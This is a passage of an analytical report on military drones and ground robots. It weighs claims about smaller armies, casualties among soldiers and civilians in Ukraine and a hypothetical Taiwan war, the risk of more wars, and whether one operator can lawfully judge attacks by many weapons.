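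Brigadier General Andriy Biletskyi, who commands Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps, is more optimistic. He has said units that fully use ground robots could need up to 30 per cent fewer front-line infantry by the end of 2026, and eventually up to 80 per cent fewer. Even if he is right, the effect on the whole army would be much smaller. If front-line infantry were a tenth of the army's people, an 80 per cent cut would reduce the total by 8 per cent, before adding the robots' operators and mechanics.

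### Planning for fewer soldiers

Countries at peace are also counting on machines, partly because they cannot find enough recruits. Britain's Strategic Defence Review of 2025 proposed a "20-40-40" mix for the army. Crewed platforms such as vehicles would make up 20 per cent, reusable uncrewed machines 40 per cent, and single-use items such as shells, missiles and one-way drones the other 40 per cent.

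The mix describes only equipment, and its effect on staffing depends on whether the new machines replace crewed ones or are added to them. As an invented example, suppose a crewed vehicle needs ten people in all, a reusable drone five and a single-use drone one. A force with 100 crewed vehicles then needs 1,000 people. If it replaces them with 20 crewed vehicles, 40 reusable drones and 40 single-use ones, it needs 440. If it keeps the 100 vehicles and adds the 80 drones, it needs 1,240. The review did not propose any further cuts to the regular army, which suggests that the new mix was not expected to reduce the number of soldiers by much.

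Britain had already cut its army from 109,600 people in 2000 to 76,950 in 2024, and the Royal Air Force from 54,600 to 31,940, according to *Ghost in the Machine* (Ferguson, 2025). The American forces missed their 2023 recruiting targets by a combined 41,000 recruits. The US Army met its target in 2024, but only after lowering it from 65,000 to 55,000. It also reorganised that year, removing posts it had trouble filling while adding counter-drone and air defence units.

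South Korea has a more lasting problem. Its forces shrank by about a fifth between 2019 and 2025, to roughly 450,000, mainly because fewer young men were reaching conscription age. Better pay can attract more volunteers, but it cannot increase the number of people in an age group, so a country in this position has to use older people, more women or more machines.

*Ares & Athena*, a journal from the British Army's research centre, argued in 2024 that teams of people and machines could give Western armies mass with relatively few operators, which is attractive to countries with recruiting problems and little tolerance for casualties. It also warned that "infanteers somewhere will be digging trenches long into the 21st century". A battalion commander told DW that infantry in Ukraine are now digging tunnels because ordinary trenches no longer protect them from drones.

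### Ferguson's case for human mass

Michael Ferguson, a US Army major and historian, thinks these plans rest on a mistake about how large wars develop. He objects to using uncrewed weapons as a reason to cut the number of people, not to the weapons themselves.

Ferguson's argument applies to wars in which a state's survival is at stake and the two sides have similar technology. Each side begins confident in its new weapons, but the enemy copies them or finds countermeasures, and the advantage disappears. In a lesser war one side might then settle, but a government fighting for survival escalates, and the other side responds. He argues that both then need huge reserves of people to hold defences and mount offensives. Destroying the enemy's equipment is rarely enough, because people have to be persuaded to give up.

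Most of his evidence comes from American history. Between 1945 and 1950, newspapers wrote about "push-button warfare" with nuclear weapons. In the Korean War, American soldiers fought from foxholes in the snow. President Eisenhower nevertheless relied on nuclear weapons to make up for smaller ground forces, and turned down the army's request for 1.5 million posts in 1955. By 1961 it was clear that the weapons did not deter small wars or help to end them, and President Kennedy changed course. Before the invasion of Iraq, the American commander expected technology to allow a new kind of war, yet Iraq and Afghanistan each eventually required more than 100,000 American troops.

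Ferguson also draws on ancient Athens, whose navy had let it fight at little risk to its own citizens. According to the historian Donald Kagan, years of easy success made the Athenians reluctant to accept the sacrifices of a different strategy when they needed one.

These cases show that new weapons did not remove the need for troops to control territory. That is important, but it is a weaker claim than the whole argument, which the cases support less well. Korea, Iraq and Afghanistan were not wars for the survival of the United States, and in the last two its enemies had nothing like its technology. Ferguson also selects cases in which technology disappointed. He mentions the 1991 Gulf War, where American technology gave a tremendous advantage, only as an exception.

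Ukraine is a closer test, since it is fighting for survival against an enemy with comparable drones. Much of what has happened there fits his argument: each side copied the other's machines, the front nearly stopped moving, and both are still looking for more people. But Tim Wilsey, a former British diplomat, thinks Russia's numbers now count for less. Writing in The National (2026), he says that a year earlier people expected Russia to win because it had more men to lose. Ukraine has since pulled troops back from the most dangerous zone. Both arguments could be partly right, because drones may have reduced the number of people needed to stop an attack without reducing the number needed to make one.

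### Forecasts of robot armies

Ferguson lists four predictions that robots would soon fill the ranks. The outcomes here are as of late 2026:

| Who and when | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Robert Cone, US Army general, 2014 | Robots could replace a quarter of American combat soldiers by 2030 | Not yet due |
| Valery Gerasimov, Russian general, 2016 | Russia could have a "fully robotized unit" in the near future | Not in the sense he meant: Russia's drone units employ over 100,000 people |
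| John Bassett, British intelligence analyst, 2017 | The US military would have more combat robots than human soldiers by 2025 | Wrong |
| Nick Carter, head of Britain's armed forces, 2020 | A quarter of Britain's troops could be robots in the 2030s | Not yet due |

Bassett was far off. The United States had about 1.28 million people on active duty in 2024, while its 2023 Replicator initiative aimed for only thousands of uncrewed machines. Ukraine came closest to what Gerasimov described, with assaults carried out by robots alone. But each robot relied on people, and the attack with 28 robots failed.

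All four forecasts compare robots with soldiers, as if one robot did one soldier's job. Ukraine has long had enough machines to count as a robot army by that measure, yet it is still severely short of people. Forecasters would do better to predict how many people a force needs for a particular task, such as holding ten kilometres of front or delivering a tonne of ammunition.

The predictions have continued. Fedorov, by then out of office, called for an "Army of Robots" in September 2026 and said that drones accounted for 95 per cent of battlefield strikes (Thomas (2026), in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). Hamish de Bretton-Gordon, a former British tank commander, suggested to The National that one crewed tank could soon control five small autonomous ones. Biletskyi's prediction of 30 per cent will be easier to check, because it has a date and refers to a specific kind of soldier.

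### Can a country afford the people?

The case against large forces is that people cost too much or are too scarce. American spending only partly supports the cost argument. According to Ferguson, the base defence budget in 2008 was about $480 billion, with 1.5 million people on active duty. By 2024 the budget request was $895 billion, for 1.28 million. The amount per person more than doubled, from $320,000 to about $700,000, without adjusting for inflation. The forces shrank but did not become cheaper, because the Pentagon spent more on other things, including weapons.

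The United States has a million fewer active members in its armed forces than in 1989. Restoring them would cost $120 billion a year, plus their equipment, assuming $120,000 each for pay, housing and health care. That is well below the $310 billion that the Pentagon requested for buying and developing equipment in 2025, so a government that thought it needed the people could find the money. Finding a million volunteers would be much harder, because recruiting had just fallen 41,000 short in a single year, and the alternative is conscription.

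Much of the disagreement therefore comes from considering different periods. Supporters of smaller forces mostly consider what a country can recruit and pay for in peacetime, while Ferguson considers what it will need in the third year of a war against an equally strong enemy. A government could accept both arguments by keeping a small force in peacetime and preparing to expand it quickly.

They disagree about whether that expansion would be necessary and whether it would work. If machines can deter an enemy or stop an invasion in the first weeks, a country may never need the extra people. Otherwise, it has to train them during the war. Ukraine can qualify an FPV pilot in about two months, so drone units can grow fast. Ferguson points out that experienced aviators and naval commanders take much longer to replace, and the same is presumably true of the sergeants and officers who lead infantry.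 Trained reservists would help and would cost less than a standing army.

Ferguson may well be right that a war between equals requires a great many people, but Ukraine shows that a government can't count on getting them. Even with the country's survival at stake, some 2 million men were avoiding service, and the average soldier at the front was 43 to 45 years old.

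## Do fewer people die?

An army that is short of recruits has good reason to send uncrewed machines where its soldiers would die. Using them also affects how many enemy soldiers and civilians die, and deaths can fall in one of these three groups while rising in another. With uncrewed machines, a government may enter a war that it would have avoided if it had to risk its own people.

### Sailors lost with their ships

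Ukrainian missiles sank the Russian cruiser Moskva in April 2022, but for nearly four years Russia blamed a fire and stormy weather. In January 2026, a Russian military court said in a press release that missiles were responsible and that 20 of the crew were dead, 8 missing and 24 wounded. The court soon deleted the release, but Mediazona's *20 KIA, 8 MIA. Full list of killed and missing sailors* (2026) names all 28 of the dead and missing. At least 20 of them were conscripts, aged 18 to 24. Russia's Defence Ministry still acknowledges only one death and lists the other 27 as missing, according to The Moscow Times (2026).

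According to the press release, these losses occurred during a six-hour struggle to save the ship. Some of the sailors may therefore have died fighting fires and flooding, which is one reason warships have large crews, but the published figures do not separate these deaths from those caused by the explosions.

The Iranian frigate IRIS Dena lost far more of its crew when an American submarine torpedoed it off Sri Lanka in March 2026. The Sri Lankan navy rescued 32 sailors and recovered 87 bodies (Michigan Public, 2026). Iran later counted 104 bodies, according to Ada Derana's *Bodies of sailors killed in warship sinking near Sri Lanka*.

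Accounts differ on how many people were aboard. Iran's foreign minister said "almost 130", while *Hegseth* (Burgess, 2026) cites a Reuters estimate of 180. The minister's figure looks slightly too low, since 104 bodies and 32 survivors make 136. The death rate was 76 per cent if 136 people were aboard, or 82 per cent if there were 180 and only the 32 survived.

The submarine that sank the Dena also had a crew, so the sinking shows how many people can die when a crewed ship is lost, but it isn't evidence of what drones can do to a ship. Ukraine loses every explosive boat that hits its target, but no sailors die aboard these boats because they are uncrewed.

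An uncrewed boat saves lives only if it replaces a crewed ship and the navy sends fewer sailors to sea.

### A war over Taiwan

The best-known public estimate of losses in a large naval war comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank that ran a war game of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan 24 times. Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham (2023), in *Wargaming a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan*, set the invasion in 2026, and three of the games used the version they considered most likely. In each of those three, the United States lost two aircraft carriers and between 7 and 20 other major warships.

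They estimated 6,960 American casualties in this version, about 3,200 of them dead. That is around 140 deaths a day, compared with 30 a day at the height of the Vietnam War and 300 in the Second World War. The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- The game tracked ships and aircraft, not people, so the researchers worked out casualties from the equipment lost.
- The count covers only the first three or four weeks and leaves out any fighting in the South China Sea. Cancian and colleagues therefore call it a floor.
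- Ships' defences work about as well as public documents suggest. Each interceptor has a 70 per cent chance of stopping a missile, and a ship fires two at each one, which gives a 91 per cent chance of stopping it.

Ships' defences have done worse in real attacks than in the game. In the game, with other safeguards included, only 5.6 per cent of slower missiles and 7.4 per cent of supersonic ones hit a ship. Since 1967, 27 per cent of missiles fired at ships that were alert and defending themselves have hit. If defences did that badly in a war over Taiwan, more American sailors would probably die, although China would suffer more because it would have more ships within reach.

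The death toll also looks low for the number of ships lost. The United States lost an average of 17 ships, including two Nimitz carriers with about 10,000 people aboard. If the other 15 had destroyer-sized crews of about 330, they carried another 5,000. Even if all 3,200 deaths happened on these ships, only 21 per cent of the people aboard died. At the Dena's rate of 76 per cent, about 11,400 would have died. The lower rate may be right, since a carrier is much harder to sink than a frigate and has other ships nearby to rescue its crew, but the estimated death toll depends heavily on this rate.

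CSIS's descriptions of the losses also differ. The full report says the United States and its allies lost thousands of personnel, while the summary by Cancian and Heginbotham, in *The First Battle of the Next War*, says tens of thousands.

Uncrewed ships could reduce these losses, but mostly on the smaller warships rather than the carriers, which have the largest crews. If uncrewed ships had replaced all 15 of the smaller warships, 5,000 fewer people would have been aboard the ships that were lost. The other 10,000 would still have been on the two carriers.

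Uncrewed aircraft might save fewer lives than one would expect. About 90 per cent of the aircraft that the United States, Japan and Taiwan lost in this version were on the ground, where Chinese missiles hit them. An uncrewed jet parked on the same airfield would be just as exposed, and so would its mechanics. Removing the pilot protects someone who might have died in the air, but a force also needs shelters, or aircraft it can spread over many small airfields, to protect everyone else at the base.

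### Hunting the operators

Moving an operator away from the machine protects the operator only if the enemy cannot reach the new position. Reaper pilots in the United States were thousands of miles from the people they were fighting, but many drone pilots in Ukraine work near the front, within range of enemy drones and artillery.

Both armies therefore have reason to look for drone pilots. Syrskyi, then Ukraine's commander-in-chief, said Ukrainian forces hit nearly 10,000 Russian drone-operator positions in May 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s drone output grew 12.7% month-on-month, but chief commander says don’t relax* (2026). That was about one in 18 of the targets Ukraine said its uncrewed systems hit that month. Shooting down an FPV drone costs the enemy a few hundred dollars, but hitting its pilot can stop all flights from the pilot's position, and a new pilot may take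 two months to train.

Syrskyi's figure is for positions hit, not deaths. Some positions may have been empty, and others may have been hit more than once. Brovdi put Russia's whole drone branch at 114,000 people that month. If every strike had killed or wounded one member, the branch would have lost almost 9 per cent of its people in a month. But many Russian operators belong to other units, so this comparison cannot confirm or disprove the claim.

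There seems to be no reliable public count of losses among Ukrainian drone pilots. Without one, we cannot say how much safer a pilot is than an infantryman, or whether the difference is shrinking as Russia gets better at finding pilots.

One-to-many control would put fewer operators in danger but make each one a more valuable target. Suppose a force flies 100 drones, and the enemy finds and kills five of its operators. The force loses control of five drones if each operator flies one, and 50 if each flies ten. An enemy would put much more effort into finding and killing operators who fly ten drones each, using more reconnaissance flights and more expensive missiles.

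A force can protect its drone operators by moving them further back or underground, placing their antennas elsewhere and training others to take over. Drones that can continue without their operator also give the enemy less reason to kill the operator. Launch crews are harder to protect because short-range drones have to take off near the front.

### How many soldiers do drones kill?

According to Army Technology (2026), Ukraine claims that its drones hit Russian targets 819,737 times in 2025 and killed or wounded 240,000 soldiers. If no strike killed or wounded more than one soldier, about 29 per cent of the strikes caused a casualty. The rest hit vehicles, weapons, buildings and other drones.

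This table sets that claim beside the others:

| Figure | What it measures | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| 240,000 in 2025 | Russian soldiers killed or wounded by drones | Ukrainian government |
| More than a third | Russian losses caused by the Unmanned Systems Forces alone | Brovdi, their commander |
| About 60% | Firepower at the front | Syrskyi |
| 95% | Battlefield strikes | Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister |
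| 75 to 80% | All combat deaths | Army Technology, which gives no source |

All the figures but the last come from a party to the war. Only the last is specifically about deaths, and readers cannot check it. The others measure different things, so they could all be true at once. For example, a strike on an empty truck counts towards the 95 per cent but not towards casualties. A shell that wounds four soldiers counts as one strike and four casualties.

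Ukrainian units have to support each claimed kill with video, which makes it harder to invent one. But they earn points for each kill, and two units that hit the same soldier might both claim him. A soldier who isn't moving in the video may still be alive.

None of these figures shows whether drones have made the war more or less deadly for soldiers. If an army replaces its shells with drones and kills the same number of people, the drones' share of deaths rises but the total stays the same. To measure the drones' effect, one would need to know how many soldiers would have died in the same battles without them.

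Accurate weapons could reduce enemy deaths by destroying equipment and sparing the people around it, but Ukraine has chosen to aim many of its strikes at people. According to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian drones killing Russian troops faster than Moscow can replace them* (2026), Brovdi said his forces deliberately target soldiers in at least 30 per cent of strikes in order to exhaust Russia's army. He claimed that since the start of winter, Ukrainian drones had killed or disabled 8,776 more soldiers than Russia had recruited. Drones are cheap enough for a pilot to chase a single soldier who would not be worth an expensive missile.

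In the most likely version of the Taiwan game, China lost roughly 15,000 soldiers at sea, and the researchers assumed that half of them died. About a third of its 7,000 casualties on land also died, bringing the total to nearly 10,000 deaths, not counting the crews of its warships. If the defender had more anti-ship drones, it might lose fewer of its own people but kill even more of the soldiers crossing the strait. The drones might also deter China from invading, which would prevent the deaths on both sides.

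### Civilians near the front

The United Nations Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine counts only the civilian casualties it can verify, so its figures are minimums. It found that short-range drones killed 395 civilians and injured 2,635 between February 2022 and April 2025 (Global Issues, *Short-range drone attacks deepen crisis on Ukrainian frontlines*, 2025). About 89 per cent of these casualties were in areas under Ukrainian control, where Russian forces carried out the attacks, and the rest were in areas that Russia occupied.

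The toll has since risen steeply. The table uses the mission's monthly figures as given in UN Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026) for May, UN Ukraine (2026) for June, Frontliner's *The drone sees its target* for July, UA.News' *Russian shelling claimed the lives of 328 people in September* (2026) for September and the Bulgarian report *Кървав октомври 2026 г* (2026) for October:

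| Month of 2026 | Killed by short-range drones | Injured by short-range drones |
|---|---|---|
| May | 64 | 539 |
| June | 89 | 588 |
| July | 111 | 710 |
| September | 87 | 475 |
| October | 68 | 380 |
| Total | 419 | 2,692 |

In these five months, short-range drones killed and injured more civilians than in the first three years of the war. July was the worst month on record. Casualties later fell, perhaps more because of a truce than because of better protection. Kherson city alone had 16 deaths from all weapons in September, but the whole Kherson region had six in October. The monitors think a temporary local ceasefire may partly explain this drop.

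The mission counted 2,957 civilian deaths from January to October 2026, and total civilian casualties were 63 per cent higher than in the same months of 2025. This rise suggests that drones have not simply replaced less accurate weapons, since total casualties might then have stayed level or fallen. In June, short-range drones killed 89 civilians, more than three times as many as artillery and rocket launchers did.

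Crewed weapons also contributed to the rise. Glide bombs, which Russian pilots release from aircraft, killed 92 civilians in October, twice as many as in September and more than short-range drones did. Short-range drones caused 19 per cent of that month's civilian casualties and glide bombs 18 per cent, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *At least 372 civilians killed in Russian attacks on Ukraine in Oct* (2026). Missiles and long-range drones together caused more than half, but the mission's summary does not separate the two. All types of drone together therefore killed more civilians than the table shows, but it is not clear how many more.

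The pilot of a short-range drone usually sees the target through a camera, so they have a better chance than an artillery crew of recognising a civilian. This protects civilians only if the pilot wants to avoid hitting them and the picture is good enough. Residents near the front told monitors that they felt "hunted" while shopping, cycling or walking their dogs, according to a press release from UN Ukraine (2026). The casualty counts do not separate deliberate attacks from mistakes.

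The count is much less complete on the Russian side of the front. Russian authorities reported that weapons of all kinds killed at least 90 civilians in occupied territory and 59 in Russia in October. The mission has no access to these areas and could verify only 12 of the deaths in occupied territory. Russia also reported that 250 civilians were killed on its own territory in the first half of 2026 and that casualties there had more than doubled in a year.

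### Would there be more wars?

Even if machines reduced deaths in each war, they could increase total deaths by making wars more common. Ferguson makes this argument in *Ghost in the Machine*, where he expects wars fought by machines to be easier to start and harder to finish. Fear of losing soldiers restrains governments, and a promise that robots will take the losses weakens that fear.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a government is in a dispute with a neighbour. If it has to send soldiers, it goes to war with a probability of 10 per cent. If it can send machines, it loses far fewer of its own people, but the probability doubles:

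| | With soldiers | With machines |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of war | 10% | 20% |
| Own deaths if there is a war | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Other deaths if there is a war | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Expected own deaths | 500 | 200 |
| Expected other deaths | 500 | 1,000 |
| Expected total | 1,000 | 1,200 |

The government's own people are safer, but more people die overall. With these numbers, total deaths rise once the chance of war passes about 17 per cent. If the machines also cut other deaths from 5,000 to 2,000, the chance of war would have to pass 33 per cent before total deaths rose. The argument therefore depends on how strongly governments respond to lower losses and how many people each war kills.

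Ferguson's history best supports the claim that a government can save its own side at the expense of civilians. He points to two strong examples, the American firebombing of Tokyo and the atomic bombing of Hiroshima, which killed hundreds of thousands of Japanese civilians because American leaders feared losing more of their own people in the Pacific. But the war had been under way for years, so these examples don't show whether safer weapons make governments start wars.

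Russia's invasion of Ukraine is evidence that a government may start a major war without such weapons. Russia sent about 150,000 troops in 2022 and began using drones heavily only later. The prospect of losing soldiers did not stop it, possibly because its leaders expected a quick victory.

The political scientists James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke tested parts of the argument in experiments that asked Americans about hypothetical military operations and varied the kind of force involved. People were generally more willing to support an attack by drones than one that put ground troops at risk. This fits Ferguson's argument, but survey respondents face no consequences for their answers, and governments do not go to war every time the public would allow it.

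Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider, who study military technology, link a president's choice between crewed and uncrewed weapons to the president's attitude to risk. If they are right, the same drones could make one president more willing to use force and have little effect on another.

Erik Lin-Greenberg, another political scientist, ran war games in which teams had to respond after the enemy shot down either a drone or a crewed aircraft. Teams that had lost a drone tended to retaliate less, since they had nobody to avenge or rescue. This suggests that drones could keep some crises from turning into wars, which is in tension with the survey result.

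Both effects can occur in the same crisis. Suppose a country flies ten crewed patrols near a rival's border. Each patrol has a 2 per cent chance of being shot down, and the country retaliates for half of its losses. It then retaliates 0.1 times on average. If it uses drones, it may fly 100 patrols, because it has no pilots to lose. The rival may also be quicker to shoot, so that each drone has a 5 per cent chance of being shot down. Even if the country retaliates for only one lost drone in ten, it retaliates 0.5 times on average, five times as often as before. If the number of patrols and the rival's willingness to shoot had stayed the same, drones would have cut retaliation to a fifth of its original level.

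Restraint after one lost drone may also not last. *What If China Blockaded of Taiwan?* (Overt Defense, 2025) reports that in CSIS's later war games of a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, teams on both sides were mostly reluctant to escalate but did so anyway. At the higher levels of escalation, the United States lost hundreds of aircraft and dozens of warships. A crisis that began with a lost drone could still lead to the sinking of ships with hundreds of people aboard.

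## Can one person judge the use of many weapons?

The pilot of one camera drone can circle a building for several minutes to find out who is inside. An operator with 30 armed drones has to divide the same minutes among 30 cameras. Whether that operator can still judge each attack depends first on how many decisions there are to make and how long each one takes.

### More decisions than time

Suppose each of 30 weapons finds something to attack once every ten minutes, and the operator needs 30 seconds each time to study the picture, look for civilians and decide. The operator would then have three decisions to make every minute, which would take 90 seconds.

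The operator can decide two of the three requests that arrive each minute, so the queue grows by one a minute. After ten minutes, ten requests are waiting, and a new one will wait five minutes. A lorry travelling at 30 kilometres an hour covers 2.5 kilometres in that time.

With 20 weapons, the work would exactly fill the operator's time only if requests came at perfectly regular intervals. If requests come at random, the average wait is more than two minutes even with 18 weapons. With 14, the operator is busy 70 per cent of the time and the average wait is about 35 seconds.

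An armed force that wants to keep all 30 weapons in use has a few ways to reduce the operator's work:

| Arrangement | Work per operator each minute | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| 30 weapons, 30 seconds per decision | 90 seconds | The queue keeps growing |
| 14 weapons | 42 seconds | More than half the weapons are idle |
| 14 seconds per decision | 42 seconds | Less time to notice a mistake |
| Three operators | 30 seconds | The control ratio falls from 30 to 10 |
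| Five targets per approval, 60 seconds each time | 36 seconds | Only 12 seconds per target |

Group approval gives the operator one minute for all five targets, which is less time per target than rushing allows. Group approval makes sense if one look can settle the question for all five, as it might with five tanks in a column on an empty road. If the five vehicles are in five different streets, the operator has only 12 seconds to check each street for bystanders.

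Requests also tend to come in bursts, because a swarm is most effective when its members arrive together. If 18 boats attack one warship, the operator makes only one decision about the target. But if 18 drones must hit 18 vehicles at the same moment, approving them one by one takes nine minutes, and the first approval is more than eight minutes old when the drones strike. The operator can accept old information, give up the simultaneous attack, or approve the vehicles as a group.

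### What the operator approves

A person can approve each target, a group of targets, or a mission with limits on its area, duration and type of target. The operator knows less about each attack as the approval gets broader:

| The operator approves | What the operator knows | If the link then fails |
|---|---|---|
| Each target | What this target looks like and what is near it | The weapon completes or abandons that attack and starts no others |
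| A group of targets | Where the group is and roughly what it contains | The weapons attack the members they can still recognise |
| A mission within limits | What is likely to be in the area and how well the software recognises it | The weapons attack whatever matches until time runs out |

Even when an operator approves each target, time passes between the decision and the explosion. If a drone needs 20 seconds to reach a vehicle, a child could walk up to it in that time. The operator can call off the attack if the link works and they are still watching that drone rather than the next of 30 weapons.

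A group of targets can change more than a single target can. Just Security describes a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a formation of enemy tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. American policy does not make clear whether the swarm may hunt for them one at a time. The commander approved an attack on a formation in a known place, but the drones would now be deciding which tanks in the area had belonged to it.

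The Pentagon's examples of a target group all contain the word "particular", as in a particular flight of aircraft or flotilla of vessels. Just Security suggests that a description as broad as "any armored vehicle" might therefore not qualify, but says the Pentagon has not stated how narrowly a group must be defined.

Mission approval depends heavily on the target type. Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, searches for enemy radars and destroys them without anybody selecting each one. A military radar gives off a distinctive signal, and few civilian objects resemble it. Military vehicles are harder to tell from civilian ones. Suppose a mission area contains ten armoured vehicles and 20 civilian lorries. The software recognises nine in ten of the armoured vehicles but mistakes one in 20 lorries for an armoured vehicle. On average, the weapons attack nine armoured vehicles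 and one lorry. If the armoured vehicles drive away before the weapons arrive, the weapons still attack one lorry on average. The share of mistaken attacks rises from a tenth to all of them, although the software and the limits are the same.

A short time limit reduces this danger, because less can change in ten minutes than in six hours. A small area also reduces it, especially if people have watched the area long enough to know who uses it.

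Directive 3000.09, the American policy on autonomous weapons, has rules for some of these problems. If a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed machine loses its link, it may not choose a target that an operator had not already selected. Weapons must also complete their attacks within the time and area that the commander and operator intended, or else stop or request further instructions. AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, a summary in a database of AI laws and policies, adds that people must be able to intervene if a weapon starts to behave in unintended ways. That ability is of little use while an enemy is jamming the link, so the limits set before launch matter most then.

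### Trusting the machine's advice

An operator with little time may start approving whatever the software proposes. Undue trust in a machine's advice, which psychologists call automation bias, can make people follow bad advice or miss a problem because the machine has not pointed it out.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both kinds of error in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students performed a simulated flying task, some with a computer that reported events and recommended actions. When the computer failed to report an event, the students using it missed the event 41 per cent of the time, while those working without a computer missed 3 per cent of the same events. When the computer gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though their other instruments showed the error.

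In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested a more military task by asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among people who knew the most. The results also depended on how difficult the task was and whether the researchers had described the adviser as highly competent.

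The second result is a concern for armed forces that want to train operators in a few weeks, because a short course might leave operators at the stage where people trust AI too much. But the participants were members of the public, and nobody would die if they were wrong. A trained soldier might be more careful, or might defer to the AI more readily when 30 weapons need a decision.

A force cannot detect automation bias from the number of approvals alone. Suppose the software proposes 100 attacks, of which five are mistakes. A careful operator rejects four of the five, and a careless one rejects only one. If both approve all 95 good proposals, the careful operator approves 96 attacks, including one mistake, and the careless one approves 99, including four. To tell them apart, trainers would have to insert false targets into exercises and count how many each operator rejects when three requests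 arrive every minute rather than one.

### Would a crew do better?

A warship has several people who could notice a mistake before the captain fires. If each of three people misses one mistake in five, and their errors are independent, all three miss the same mistake less than 1 per cent of the time. If they all rely on the same wrong information, the chance could be as high as 20 per cent, the same as for one person.

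On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship had several hundred crew and Aegis, the most advanced air defence system of its time. The crew were fighting Iranian gunboats when they mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them. Aegis had correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing, but sailors in the control room reported that it was descending.

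One officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial. The captain acknowledged this but still fired, about seven minutes after the airliner had taken off. The commander of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, had judged the aircraft to be no threat. Navy investigators blamed stress and the crew's tendency to fit new information to the attack they expected. The Vincennes case is therefore poor evidence that people trust machines too much, since the crew would have done better to believe their computer. It shows that many people in one room can share a mistake, and that a correct doubt may not stop an attack.

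In 2003, crews of the American Patriot air defence system made nearly the opposite error. On 23 March, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado and killed its two crew members. The software had classified the aircraft as a missile homing in on the battery's radar, and the soldiers had about a minute to decide whether to fire. On 2 April, Patriots shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system had identified the jet as a ballistic missile.

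In 2005, the Defense Science Board reviewed the Patriot's performance and found that the system operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The board also noted that coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties during the main fighting and that some 60 Patriot units could observe them. With so many chances for error, even a very rare fault was likely to kill somebody. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, which would require changes to the software, displays and training.

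Skitka and colleagues compared two-person crews with individuals in *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000). The crews were just as likely as individuals to miss events that the computer had not reported and to follow its wrong advice. Training people about automation bias reduced how often they followed wrong advice, but not how often they missed events.

A second person is more useful if they have a different source of information, such as a separate camera or contact with civilian air traffic control, and the authority to stop an attack. Two people looking at the same screen may be more confident than one without judging much better. This weakens the case against one-to-many control, because replacing a crew with one operator loses less judgement if the crew only repeated the computer's output than if someone in the crew would have checked that output.

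Soldiers who see the target themselves can also be wrong. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) begins with his American Ranger platoon 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. He still uses this experience to argue for human judgement over autonomous weapons.

### What the law requires

The law of war places three main duties on anyone who plans or decides on an attack. They are set out most fully in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that most states have joined. The United States has not ratified it but accepts the basic duties as binding.

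- Distinction requires attackers to aim only at fighters and military objects, not at civilians.
- Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.
- Precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target and reduce harm to civilians. They must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

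None of these rules requires a person to approve each shot, so approving a group can be lawful. But the protocol forbids bombardment that treats several clearly separate military targets in a town as a single target. The drafters had the area bombing of cities in mind, which differs from a swarm that strikes each target accurately. Even so, the rule suggests that an operator who treated all the military targets in a town as one would still have to consider what lies between them.

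Proportionality is the hardest of the three to hand over to software. A camera may be able to count the people near a vehicle, but it cannot measure the military value of destroying the vehicle, which depends on the commander's plan and may change during the battle. If another unit has already blocked the road, destroying a bridge may no longer justify any risk to the people on it. A commander who approved the strike an hour earlier would have to remember to withdraw the approval.

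The duty to cancel an attack also requires somebody to be able to learn that the facts have changed. Soldiers who surrender, or are too badly wounded to fight, gain legal protection immediately. An operator watching one position could see a white cloth appear. If that operator has approved attacks on 30 positions and is looking at a different one, either the software must recognise the surrender by itself or the weapons must be able to wait until the operator can check.

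"Feasible" leaves room for argument. A commander could say that checking each target was not feasible because one person had to direct 30 weapons, but the commander's own force chose to assign that many. A lawyer would probably ask whether the force could have used fewer weapons or more operators, and whether the situation was urgent. Fewer checks are easier to defend when missiles are minutes from a ship than when a swarm is searching a village for trucks.

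### The American rules

Deputy defence secretary Ashton Carter issued Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The current version, from January 2023, requires people who authorise or operate these weapons to use appropriate care and obey the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement (Garamone 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*). The update also created a working group on autonomous weapons (Emmons 2023, *Defense Department Updates Autonomous Weapons Systems Directive*).

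Breaking Defense reported that Horowitz, who then held a senior Pentagon post, called the 2023 directive "not a major policy change" and said it did not prohibit the development of any particular weapon. The directive's central requirement, that operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", is deliberately vague. Just Security cites a 2016 statement to the United Nations in which the United States argued that the right level varies with the situation. That is reasonable up to a point, since an empty stretch of sea needs less checking than a city street, but it also means that the directive sets no minimum time per decision and no maximum number of weapons per person.

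The White House gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. That deadline passed on 3 September 2026, and the new text doesn't seem to be public. The order, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), also requires a yearly review and says that military AI must be controllable. It defines this as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". An operator who watches 30 weapons and can stop any of them might meet this definition without approving any attack.

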